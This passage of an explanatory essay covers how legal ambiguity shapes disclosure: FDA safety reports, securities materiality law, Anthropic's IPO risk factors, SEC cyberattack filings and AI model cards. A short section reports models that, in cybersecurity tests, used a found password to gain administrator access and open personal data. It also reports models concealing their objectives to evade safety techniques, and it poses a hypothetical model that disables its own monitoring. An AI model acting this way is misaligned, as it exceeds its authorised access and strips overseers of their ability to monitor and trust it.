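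Under the new FDA documents, all IND safety reports must also go to the ethics board, according to NIH's *Guidance on submitting IND safety reports to the IRB*. If companies keep reporting events that do not qualify, investigators will have less freedom to filter them out.

It is too early to judge the guidance by its results. *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making*, a British interview study published in July 2026, found that trial staff still saw inconsistencies between the organisations running trials and between regulators. They wanted shared examples and training, much as American companies had a decade earlier. But the interviews took place before new British regulations took effect, and the study did not measure how companies have responded to FDA's guidance. FDA could measure that response by repeating its 2015 audit with the same criteria and by checking a sample of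 the events that companies decided not to report.

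## Company forecasts and the fear of shareholder lawsuits

Drug companies over-report mainly because they fear accusations of hiding something. Publicly traded companies also have to worry about what they say, because investors who bought shares before a price fall often sue. These investors build their case from the company's own forecasts, press releases and filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. A company can avoid some of these lawsuits by making no forecasts, which are mostly voluntary. But if it knows that profits are about to fall and keeps quiet, investors may sue over its silence.

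### A test with no number in it

Most of these cases depend on materiality, the test of whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. The current wording of the test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC's voting shares from its founder and his family, and the two companies then asked shareholders to approve the sale of TSC's assets to National. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the document sent to voters left out facts about how much control National already had, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

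An appeals court had sided with Northway, reasoning that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court found this too broad and required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important. The fact must actually matter to the shareholder's decision, but it need not change anyone's vote. Courts now apply the same test to investors deciding whether to buy or sell.

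The Court raised the threshold partly to prevent over-reporting. It said that if companies were liable for trivial omissions, frightened managers might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The FDA raised its reporting threshold in 2010 for a similar reason.

Neither change produced a bright-line rule, because "substantial likelihood" is not defined as a percentage and the reasonable shareholder is hypothetical. A judge can decide before trial that an omitted fact was material only if it is so obviously important that reasonable people could not disagree. The Court decided that none of TSC's omissions, including the one about the chairman, was that obviously important.

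A company that loses a customer worth 4% of its sales cannot look up whether it must disclose the loss, so it has to judge how much the loss matters. It might hardly matter to a supermarket chain, but it could matter a great deal to a start-up that has just promised investors rapid growth. A fixed threshold of 5% would be easier to apply but would miss the start-up's loss. A listed company has to make the same judgment when deciding whether it must report a cyberattack.

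### Silence and half-truths

SEC rules require listed companies to disclose some facts. Item 303, for example, covers "known trends or uncertainties" that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on sales or income. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether investors can sue for fraud when a company leaves out such a trend.

A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil that is typically about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to apply by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the heavy fuel oil was declining, and its share price fell 41%. Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), the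 SEC's general rule against misleading statements.

The Court ruled unanimously that investors cannot use this rule to sue over a "pure omission", where a company says nothing. They must identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading, which the Court called a half-truth. Different rules apply when a company registers shares for sale.

| What the company did | Can investors sue? |
|---|---|
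| Made a false statement about a material fact | Yes |
| Made a true statement that was misleading without another material fact | Yes |
| Left a required fact out of a regular report, without making anything else misleading | Not under Rule 10b-5(b) |
| Left a required material fact out of a registration statement for new shares | Yes, under section 11 of the Securities Act |

Suppose a listed AI developer finds in testing that a model sometimes switches off its own monitoring. If the company never mentions monitoring in its annual report, investors have no half-truth to sue over. If it states there that it monitors all internal use of its models, leaving out the test result could make that statement misleading. The company could add the result, but its lawyers may find it simpler to delete the statement.

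The ruling is fairly clear, and it gives companies a clear reason to say less. It is less clear how much a company must add once it has raised a subject. Saying nothing also has risks, because the SEC can still take action against a company that breaks its disclosure rules, and a legal defence would not have restored Macquarie's share price.

### The 1995 safe harbour

Congress tried to make forecasts legally safer for companies with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Lawmakers hoped to "provide certainty that forward-looking statements will not be actionable", according to the committee report quoted in FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*. The Act's safe harbour covers projections of revenue and profit, management's plans, and the assumptions behind them. It applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still sue.

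Under the U.S. Code, a company can qualify for protection in two main ways. It can label a forecast as forward-looking and add "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could make it wrong. It is also protected if investors cannot prove that the executive officer who made or approved the forecast knew it was false, so a careless forecast can still qualify.

The cautionary language is especially valuable because a judge can often assess it by reading the company's documents. Investors usually need internal emails to find out what an executive knew, and the search for them, called discovery, can be slow and expensive. A company that wins on its cautionary language may avoid discovery.

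But Congress did not define "meaningful". A drug company that forecasts $500 million in sales and adds only that "actual results may vary" has given investors no useful warning. It would be more useful to add that a rival's trial will finish in June and could halve the company's market. Most warnings fall between these two, so a company that relies on the safe harbour replaces one uncertainty about liability with uncertainty about whether its warning is meaningful. California's SB 53 has a similar uncertainty in its good-faith exception.

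In *Asher v. Baxter*, a 2004 case about a medical products company, a federal appeals court made it harder for companies to show early in a lawsuit that their warnings were adequate. According to an article from the law firm Paul, Weiss, the court required discovery on that question unless the warnings had named the risk that came true. Companies cannot know in advance which risk that will be, so the ruling gave them a reason to list every risk.

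Some commentators expected companies to make fewer forecasts in response. The Paul, Weiss article, written about two years later, concluded that fears of the safe harbour's demise had not come true. That was a lawyer's assessment of a legal protection his firm's clients could use, and it is weak evidence of how many forecasts companies made.

### What companies did when the legal risk changed

Researchers have measured companies' responses more directly, with conflicting results. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) studied about 500 computer and drug companies before and after the 1995 act. After the act, more of them forecast earnings or sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among companies that had been more exposed to lawsuits, which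 suggests that it was due at least partly to the act, rather than entirely to a technology boom.

However, FindLaw reports that the SEC observed that companies had not used the safe harbour to improve the amount and quality of their forward-looking disclosures. The SEC gave the lack of guidance from courts as one explanation. The SEC's finding and the study's can both be true if the safe harbour mattered mainly in industries where investors sue often, such as those studied. The SEC's explanation is also one of the few pieces of evidence here about ambiguity itself, because Congress had offered protection but companies could not tell how far it went.

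In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) examined 827 lawsuits that investors filed over companies' disclosures between 1996 and 2005. They found that after being sued, the companies gave investors less information, with no sign of improvement in what they did disclose. The 1995 safe harbour was available throughout, but it evidently did not reassure the companies. Some of the decline may have had other causes, because investors tend to sue after bad news, and a company in trouble may find its next year harder to predict.

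Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, avoided this problem by studying a legal change that companies did not cause. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states made it harder for shareholders to bring derivative suits, in which they sue a company's managers on the company's behalf. Because the states acted in different years, the researchers could compare companies affected by a new law with unaffected companies at the same time. Companies disclosed more when these lawsuits became harder to bring. They issued more earnings forecasts, made more voluntary filings with the SEC and wrote longer discussions of their results, although longer discussions may not be more informative.

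All these studies except the SEC's suggest that companies speak more freely when they have less to fear from lawsuits. But *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) found that companies made fewer earnings forecasts when their risk of being sued fell and more when it rose. The study compared companies affected by three legal events that raised or lowered this risk with similar unaffected companies.

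### Why the results conflict

Shareholders can sue a company for an optimistic forecast that turns out to be wrong or for withholding bad news. Suppose managers learn that profits will fall and expect the news to reduce the share price by $2. If they wait two months, and investors buy 5 million shares in the meantime, those investors will overpay by $10 million. If the investors have a 10% chance of recovering this money in court, waiting costs the company $1 million on average, while announcing the news at once carries almost no legal risk.

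Now suppose the managers expect good results, and a forecast would raise the price by $2. The forecast has a 20% chance of being wrong, in which case investors who bought 5 million shares will again have overpaid by $10 million. With the same 10% chance of recovery, the expected legal cost of the forecast is $200,000.

If a court ruling doubles investors' chance of winning, delaying bad news costs $2 million and forecasting good news costs $400,000. The company with bad news then has more reason to disclose it early, while the company with good news has more reason to stay quiet. The total number of forecasts can rise or fall depending on how many companies are in each position, so careful studies of different companies and periods can reach opposite answers.

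The example simplifies the law. Investors who sue over a delay generally have to point to something the company said that the delay made misleading. But most listed companies have recently made optimistic statements that investors could cite.

The kind of lawsuit probably matters too. Derivative suits concern managers' conduct in general, and the new state laws also weakened shareholders' control over managers. Some companies may have disclosed more to reassure investors who had lost that protection. The legal events that Houston and colleagues studied did not give companies this reason to disclose more.

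None of these studies isolates the effect of ambiguity. They examine differences in how likely or costly a lawsuit is, and a company could respond to those even if every rule were clear. The 1995 act comes closest, but it reduced liability and introduced a vague condition at the same time, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

### Warnings that get longer

The safest response to uncertainty about liability may be to keep the forecast and surround it with warnings. Companies list these in the "risk factors" section of their filings. Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chairman, supported extending the requirement for this section to annual and quarterly reports when he was a commissioner in 2005. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he recalled that he and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management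 up at night". The section is now, on average, one of the longest in an annual report.

SEC rules already require companies to discuss material risks and discourage generic ones. In 2020 the agency added a rule that a company with more than 15 pages of risk factors must also provide a summary. Atkins said that some companies may have cut their sections to under 15 pages, but many more kept the long version and added a summary. At many large companies the section became longer. The page threshold was clear, but companies could comply by adding a summary, which was easier than deciding which warnings they could safely remove.

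Atkins suggested that if companies write risk factors mainly to defend against lawsuits, the SEC could promise that leaving out widely publicised events that affect most businesses would not count as a material omission. Companies could then drop general warnings about natural disasters and concentrate on their own problems. He also suggested a shared list of common risks that companies could refer to. His explanation of companies' motives is a regulator's opinion, and he was arguing for lighter regulation, but it fits the incentives that the safe harbour and *Asher* created.

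Specific warnings seem to help readers. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how much of each risk section consisted of details such as names, dates, places and amounts. "We depend on certain suppliers" scores low, while a sentence naming the factory that makes 80% of a company's chips scores high. Share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk sections, and analysts could better assess those companies' risks. The measure is crude, since a paragraph can be full of names and still omit the main risk, but it distinguishes informative warnings from boilerplate better than a page count does.

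### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic had to apply these rules to AI safety when it went public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 26 October, and on 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The 1995 safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings, and section 11 lets investors sue over required facts that a registration statement leaves out. Both give a company strong reasons to mention every risk it can think of. Cautionary language can still help in court because judges have developed their own version of the protection, which Atkins also mentioned.

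The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing run to 69,800 words, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Those of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, run to 50,400 words, and Meta's run to 15,600. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, had 38 pages of them in a filing of more than 250.

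SpaceX was subject to the same securities laws, so legal pressure alone cannot explain why Anthropic wrote so much more. Anthropic may have had more risks to describe or more cautious lawyers. Its founders have also talked about the dangers of AI for years, so omitting those dangers from the filing would have looked strange.

Many of the safety warnings are broad. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of systems that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". The company also told investors that its ability to build models might advance faster than its safety measures, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

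Other passages are more specific to Anthropic. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) could undermine that work. Nolan also reports that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Investors could learn from this that the company is less sure of its own safety tests than the popularity of its products might suggest.

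The most specific safety disclosure that Mills describes is about four models that gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more login details, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

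The law on half-truths gives a company good reason to include such an incident. If Anthropic had warned only that its models "could" break into outside systems, investors might later have argued that it had presented a past event as a mere possibility. In this case, the fear of a lawsuit encourages a company to be more informative. But Anthropic may have had other reasons to disclose the incidents, and it had published concerns about cybersecurity before it filed.

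### The same risks in Anthropic's safety documents

In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The new estimate appeared in a 186-page risk report, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. The registration statement's account of the break-ins may have given readers of the August report more detail, but it probably would not have changed their overall view.

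The risk reports are closer to a company-wide list of risk factors than the system cards are. Anthropic explained in its first report under the current version of its safety framework that the cards analyse some dimensions of risk. The reports consider how dangerous the company's systems are as a whole, given their capabilities and the safeguards in place.

The reports can also be much more precise about the limits of the evidence. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a risk assessment discussing its model Claude Mythos Preview, covering how harm might occur, how the company had assessed the risk and what evidence it had. Three days later it issued corrections, one of which clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of the company's monitoring system. A competent reader would trust the monitoring somewhat less after learning that.

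The broad warnings in the registration statement are harder to use in this way. The phrase "catastrophic or existential risks" comes without a likelihood or test result, and it would read the same whether the danger had doubled or halved since the previous year. A change from "very low" to "low" is also imprecise, but it at least shows which way Anthropic thinks the risk is moving. The registration statement is more useful for understanding how an accident could hurt the business, such as by causing losses that no insurer would cover.

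Commentators disagreed about how frank the filing was. Mills called it "unusually candid". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played down the danger, mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Both readings are reasonable. The warnings are extraordinary compared with those in most companies' filings, but Mowshowitz was comparing them with what Anthropic says elsewhere. He also described such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate with a few parts that matter, and 69,800 words make those parts harder to find.

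Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company had said little about the risks to everyone else. That follows largely from the materiality standard, under which companies disclose what matters to an investor. Harm to the public counts if it could lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. For example, Anthropic warned that its safety measures might fall behind, and it listed the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation and business. A company could comply fully with the law and still leave out a danger that would hurt many people without affecting its share price.

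Since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, investors who lose money have also had a reason to search its system cards and risk reports for half-truths. The company can now use the 1995 safe harbour for its forecasts, but not for statements about what a test found. If fear of shareholder lawsuits discourages detail, its future system cards should contain fewer admissions like the one about the monitoring system than those from before the offering.

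## Public companies reporting cyberattacks to investors

Since December 2023, an SEC rule has required listed companies to promptly report material cyberattacks, meaning those that investors would consider important. A company has to make that judgment within days of discovering an attack, often before it knows what the hackers took. In May 2024 an SEC official explained how companies should label these reports, but the rule's wording did not change. Comparing reports from before and after that explanation therefore gives a rough test of how clearer instructions affect disclosure.

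### A fixed deadline that starts with a judgment

Companies use Form 8-K to tell investors about important events between their regular reports. Item 1.05 of the form, "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", requires a company to report an attack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The report must describe the attack's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely material impact. If the company does not yet know the impact, it must say so and amend the report later. It can delay reporting only if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

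Item 8.01, "Other Events", is voluntary and has no deadline or list of required contents. According to Jenner & Block's *The SEC’s Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions*, companies can use it for anything they consider important to shareholders that the form does not cover elsewhere.

Item 1.05 sets a bright-line limit of four days, but the clock starts only when the company decides that the attack is material. If a company detects hackers on one Monday and decides the following Monday that the attack is material, it has until that Friday to file. If it decides that the attack is not material, it never has to file. Companies must make the decision "without unreasonable delay", which is another standard. Under California's SB 53, the deadline runs from discovery, so a developer cannot gain time by debating how much an incident matters.

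### Deciding in the first days of an attack

Besides its immediate losses, a company should weigh harm to its reputation and customer relationships, and the chance of lawsuits or investigations. A retailer whose website is down can estimate its lost sales within hours, but it may need weeks to learn whether the hackers copied customers' card numbers, and months to learn whether those customers have stopped buying.

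Reporting early also carries risks. In January 2021 an attack disrupted online banking at Flagstar, an American bank, for several days. Flagstar filed a report under Item 8.01 saying that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer information. The SEC alleged that the bank had learned a day earlier that the attackers had taken customers' names, social security numbers and account balances. The SEC also found that the bank's procedures did not explain how to assess materiality or who should do it. Flagstar settled in December 2024 for $3.5 million without admitting or denying the findings, according to *Lessons Learned* (2025), an analysis by Debevoise, a law firm that tracks cyberattack reports. On the SEC's account, Flagstar already knew the important facts, so the case is poor evidence about ambiguity. But it shows that a company can face a penalty for what it says in a voluntary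 report.

Companies may also be unsure what counts as one incident, because the SEC's definition includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five financial trade groups, objects that it is unclear whether a series can include similar attacks by different hackers, or attacks a year apart. Suppose thieves steal $50,000 from a small bank 40 times. The $2 million total could be material even if no single theft is.

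### Early reports under the "material" item

Many of the first companies to use Item 1.05 had not decided that their attacks were material. Bloomberg Law's *Companies Take Conservative Approach to New SEC Rules* (2024) examined the ten that had used it by 15 March 2024. Seven were unsure whether the attack was material. Only V.F. Corporation, a clothing company, explicitly reported a material impact, though it had not yet determined whether the attack would materially harm its finances.

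Half of the ten companies reported within four business days of the attack, although their deadline started only once they judged the attack material. Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024) noted that companies were disclosing attacks faster than they could analyse the financial effects.

Fear of missing the deadline is a plausible explanation. A company that reports within four business days of detecting an attack cannot be late, even if a regulator later thinks the company should have made its judgment sooner. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), from another law firm, suggests that companies may have feared being second-guessed. Some lawyers advised more restraint. Lynn (2024), a securities lawyer, told companies to use Item 1.05 only when they had to, because a report was likely to attract attention from the SEC and people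 looking for a lawsuit.

The rule probably did not prompt all of these reports. Bloomberg Law found that companies had filed 12 reports mentioning cybersecurity incidents under Item 8.01 in the same months a year earlier, before Item 1.05 existed. Some early filers may therefore have been companies that would have reported without the rule and chose the new item because it had "cybersecurity" in its title.

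### The SEC asks companies to separate their reports

On 21 May 2024 Erik Gerding, who directed the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for attacks they had found to be material. He encouraged them to report attacks that were immaterial, or that they had not yet judged, under a different item, such as 8.01. In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, he warned that if companies reported every attack under Item 1.05, investors might mistake immaterial attacks for material ones, and vice versa.

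Gerding wrote that voluntary reports were valuable to investors and that he did not want companies to stop making them. A company that used Item 8.01 still had to decide without unreasonable delay whether the attack was material. If it decided that it was, it had to file again under Item 1.05 within four business days. Gerding's statement was mainly guidance on which item to use when a company was unsure whether an attack was material. It had no legal force and set no threshold for materiality.

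Three days later SEC staff began a review of Item 1.05 reports, and by 26 July they had sent 14 letters to companies. AT&T had used the item to report the theft of call and text records covering nearly all its customers. The staff asked why, when the company had not yet determined whether its finances would suffer. AT&T argued that an attack could be material even if there was no material impact to disclose, and the staff disagreed.

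AT&T had a reasonable point, because investors might want to know about a theft that large regardless of its cost. Gerding had also accepted that a company could find an attack material before it knew the impact. Such a company should use Item 1.05, but one that expects no material impact should not. In the first week of an attack, a company may not know which case applies.

### Before and after the statement

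Debevoise counted the companies that reported attacks under each item.

| | Before the statement | After it, to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Of these, reported a material impact at first | 2 | 5 |
| Companies using Item 8.01 | 6 (from January 2024) | 28 |

The later period was longer, so these figures are monthly rates. After the statement, use of Item 1.05 fell from about 3.3 companies a month to 1.2, while use of Item 8.01 rose from 1.3 to 3.8. The combined rate rose from 4.6 to 5.0, but three companies used Item 8.01 first and Item 1.05 later, and counting each of them only once makes the later rate 4.6 too. Companies therefore seem to have changed where they reported attacks, but not how often.

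Item 1.05 reports also became more informative. Before the statement, 12% of companies using the item reported a material impact in their first filing, compared with 56% afterwards. Two more companies reported one in a later amendment, bringing the total to nine of 26. These numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the increase. If the seven companies that reported a material impact at first had been randomly distributed among the 26, at least five would have been among those that filed after the statement only about 3% of the time.

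Greenberg Traurig found a similar pattern in a separate count. From April 2024 to February 2025, 26 companies used Item 8.01 and 15 used Item 1.05. Its figure for Item 1.05 is higher than Debevoise's partly because it includes the weeks before the statement. Six of the 15 specified a material impact, which no company using Item 1.05 had done before April 2024.

Counts of companies that reported a material impact differ. Greenberg Traurig found no amendment that confirmed one, while Debevoise found two. JD Supra's *2024 SEC Cybersecurity Rule Updates* applied a stricter test, which required a material impact on both operations and financial condition. It found that the first initial report to describe both was a restaurant company's in December 2024, the 26th under the item. An attack that closes a factory for a week can badly disrupt operations or reduce one quarter's profit without much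 effect on the company's overall finances.

Reports under Item 8.01 are less useful individually. Greenberg Traurig found them much shorter, usually with only a general overview of the attack. Companies also use the item both for attacks they have found immaterial and for those they have not yet judged. In August 2026, for example, Levi Strauss used it to report that someone had gained access to three employees' computers, according to *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range*, a table compiled from SEC filings. Unless a company explains its reasoning, investors cannot tell whether it has found such an attack immaterial or is still investigating.

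### How much the statement explains

The statement is better evidence about the effect of clarity than most of the changes in the chemical, drug and environmental cases, because the instructions changed on a known date while the rule and its penalties stayed the same. But every company received the new instructions at once, so there is no comparison group. The staff's letters followed almost immediately, and some companies may have switched items to avoid receiving one. Companies were also gaining experience with a new rule and could copy each other's filings.

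The number and severity of attacks also varied. A run of milder attacks could have reduced the use of Item 1.05 even without any statement, but it would not easily explain why the remaining reports were more likely to describe a material impact.

It is less clear whether voluntary reporting held up after 2024. ComplianceHub, a compliance website, reports that Debevoise's count, updated on 21 May 2026, included 29 companies that had used Item 1.05 and 50 that had used Item 8.01, with five using both. If Debevoise counted consistently, only three more companies had used Item 1.05 since the end of 2024, and about 16 more had used Item 8.01. That would be roughly one a month for the two items together, compared with almost five a month before.

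Attacks do not seem to have become rarer. Hinton (2026), in *Half Of This Year's Manufacturing Ransomware Came From Groups That Did Not*, cites counts of manufacturers hit by ransomware attacks, in which criminals disable a victim's systems or threaten to publish its data unless it pays. The count for January to July rose from 593 in 2024 to 847 in 2025 and 1,183 in 2026. However, many of these victims may be private or foreign companies that never file a Form 8-K.

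The size of the decline in reports is uncertain because counts differ. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) found 54 Item 1.05 reports from 36 companies by November 2025, more companies than Debevoise counted six months later. But SIFMA also says Item 1.05 filings fell by more than half in 2025.

If reporting did fall this much, the Gerding statement is an unlikely cause, because companies kept reporting at the same overall rate for the rest of 2024. Weaker fear of enforcement may explain it better, since companies that had protected themselves by reporting attacks they weren't sure they had to report would have had less reason to continue. Two SEC commissioners who had voted against the rule, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, publicly criticised the agency's cyber cases, and the SEC came under new leadership in 2025. By May 2026 it had not brought a case over a late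 or inadequate Item 1.05 report.

### Whether to keep the rule

In January 2026 Atkins, the SEC's chairman, ordered a review of Regulation S-K, the agency's main list of what companies must disclose. Debevoise (2026) reports that he thought the regulation often required plainly immaterial information. The regulation includes Item 106, which requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risks. SIFMA and the other trade groups used the review to ask the SEC to repeal both Item 106 and Item 1.05, although Item 1.05 is part of Form 8-K, not Regulation S-K.

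The groups' strongest argument is that a public report can alert other criminals to a weakness the company has not yet fixed. They also say attackers have threatened to report victims to the SEC unless the victims pay. Banks already report cyberattacks confidentially to several federal agencies, which can warn others without making the attack public. A company that must describe an attack before understanding it may also give evidence to shareholders who sue, or to an insurer that wants to refuse its claim.

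The groups also argue that Item 1.05 has caused confusion and over-reporting, and that the move to Item 8.01 shows companies do not need a separate rule. The filing counts support the first claim for early 2024 but only weakly support repeal. Companies moved to Item 8.01 because the SEC asked them to, and the SEC's statement had already reduced the confusion by the end of that year. Voluntary reports also cannot replace mandatory ones for the attacks that companies would most like to hide. Bloomberg Law found no more than two cyber reports under Item 8.01 in the same winter months of any year from 2019 to 2022. If Item 1.05 were repealed, companies would still have to disclose material attacks under more general rules, but without the four-day deadline.

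If the SEC keeps the rules, the groups want it to state that the 1995 safe harbour covers forecasts about an attack's scope, impact and repair. This would reduce ambiguity about liability without removing the deadline, but it would not protect a false statement about what hackers had already taken. The groups also want Item 106 to cover only incidents that cause actual harm and serious disruption, instead of any incident that "jeopardizes" a system or its data. That test would be easier to apply, but a bank could leave out a large theft of customer data that did not interrupt its business.

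In a July 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, Atkins considered a "materiality overlay" that would let companies omit anything Regulation S-K requires if it is immaterial. He did not mention cyberattacks. The overlay could shorten the annual descriptions under Item 106, but would have little effect on Item 1.05, which already covers only material attacks. It would also require companies to make more of the materiality judgments they found difficult in early 2024. Atkins acknowledged that the overlay would work only if companies were willing to leave immaterial information out.

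By mid-November 2026 the SEC had proposed cutting what companies disclose about executive pay (Law360, *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*), but it does not appear to have proposed any change to Item 1.05.

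## Model cards and system cards

For most of the time that AI developers have published model cards, no law has set a deadline for them or specified their contents, whereas the SEC does both for reports of material cyberattacks. Developers decided which models needed a card, when to publish it and what to include. In 2023 and 2024, several also signed public pledges, which used broad terms and carried no penalties. California made part of the practice compulsory in January 2026.

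### From a research proposal to public pledges

In 2019 a group led by Margaret Mitchell, then a researcher at Google, proposed that every trained model come with a short model card. The card would explain what the model was for and how well it worked, with separate results for different groups of people. A company selling software that detects smiles in photographs, for instance, would give its error rates by age and gender, so customers could see whether it failed more often for some groups.

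Model cards suit a model with one task better than a chatbot that millions of people use for different purposes. System cards therefore also describe how a company deploys the model. Fakier suggests in *System Cards Go Hard* that the first system card may have been the one for the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic later published its own.

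According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google, OpenAI and other companies promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major public releases of models more powerful than the current state of the art. The reports were to include safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The pledge applied to "significant" releases but did not define "significant" or specify when a model counted as released or how soon afterwards the company had to publish.

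A G7 code of conduct followed in October 2023, and in May 2024 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Both included promises to report publicly on models' capabilities and limitations. Under the Seoul commitments, a company could withhold details of its safety evaluations if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company decided for itself whether these exceptions applied.

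### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, although it said the model led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) explains that Google considered the release "experimental" and planned to publish the card later.

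Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after releasing the model. In it, Google said a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, with separate reports on dangerous capabilities. It published a longer report in late June. This was consistent with Google's usual practice. According to Gülen's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage, and kept some safety findings for a separate audit.

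Google could therefore argue that it published the card early, because the model was still a preview, while its critics thought the card was late because the public could already use the model. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

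The pledges were unclear about timing, so ambiguity could explain the delay. It explains the card's lack of detail less well, because companies had promised at Seoul to explain how outsiders took part in assessing their models. The lawmakers also complained that the card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations". In April, Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. It named the British institute in August, so it could evidently have shared that fact earlier without much harm.

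### OpenAI and GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report for it. According to Nolan, the company's reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, outperformed it on many benchmarks.

The White House pledge supports OpenAI's position fairly well, because it covered only models more powerful than the state of the art. But a weaker model can still create new risks if it is cheaper to run or has weaker safeguards, and a business using GPT-4.1 learns very little about it from a card for o3. OpenAI's test also excludes more releases as the company's models improve. A developer that always keeps one model ahead of its others could release most of its products without a card.

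OpenAI did publish a system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, but only weeks after the first release. That looks more like a missed deadline than a disagreement about scope. The pledges set no penalty for either, so both companies risked little except criticism.

### What SB 53 changed

SB 53's transparency report is due by the time a developer deploys the model. The act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, with an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company could use the exception for a contract with outside testers, but would struggle to apply it to a public release.

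| Release | White House pledge of 2023 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model, open to the public as an "experiment" | Report expected, but at no fixed time | Report due by the day of release |
| A new model weaker than the developer's best | Probably no report | Report due if training used more than 10²⁶ operations |
| A retrained version under the same name | Unclear | Report due if "substantially modified" |

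The law would have settled most of the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, assuming the model was above the computing threshold. It would also have replaced OpenAI's comparison between models with a numerical threshold. A fixed threshold removes a developer's doubt about its duty, but outsiders can check whether a model exceeds it only if someone publishes how much computing was used to train the model. OpenAI has not published that figure for GPT-4.1.

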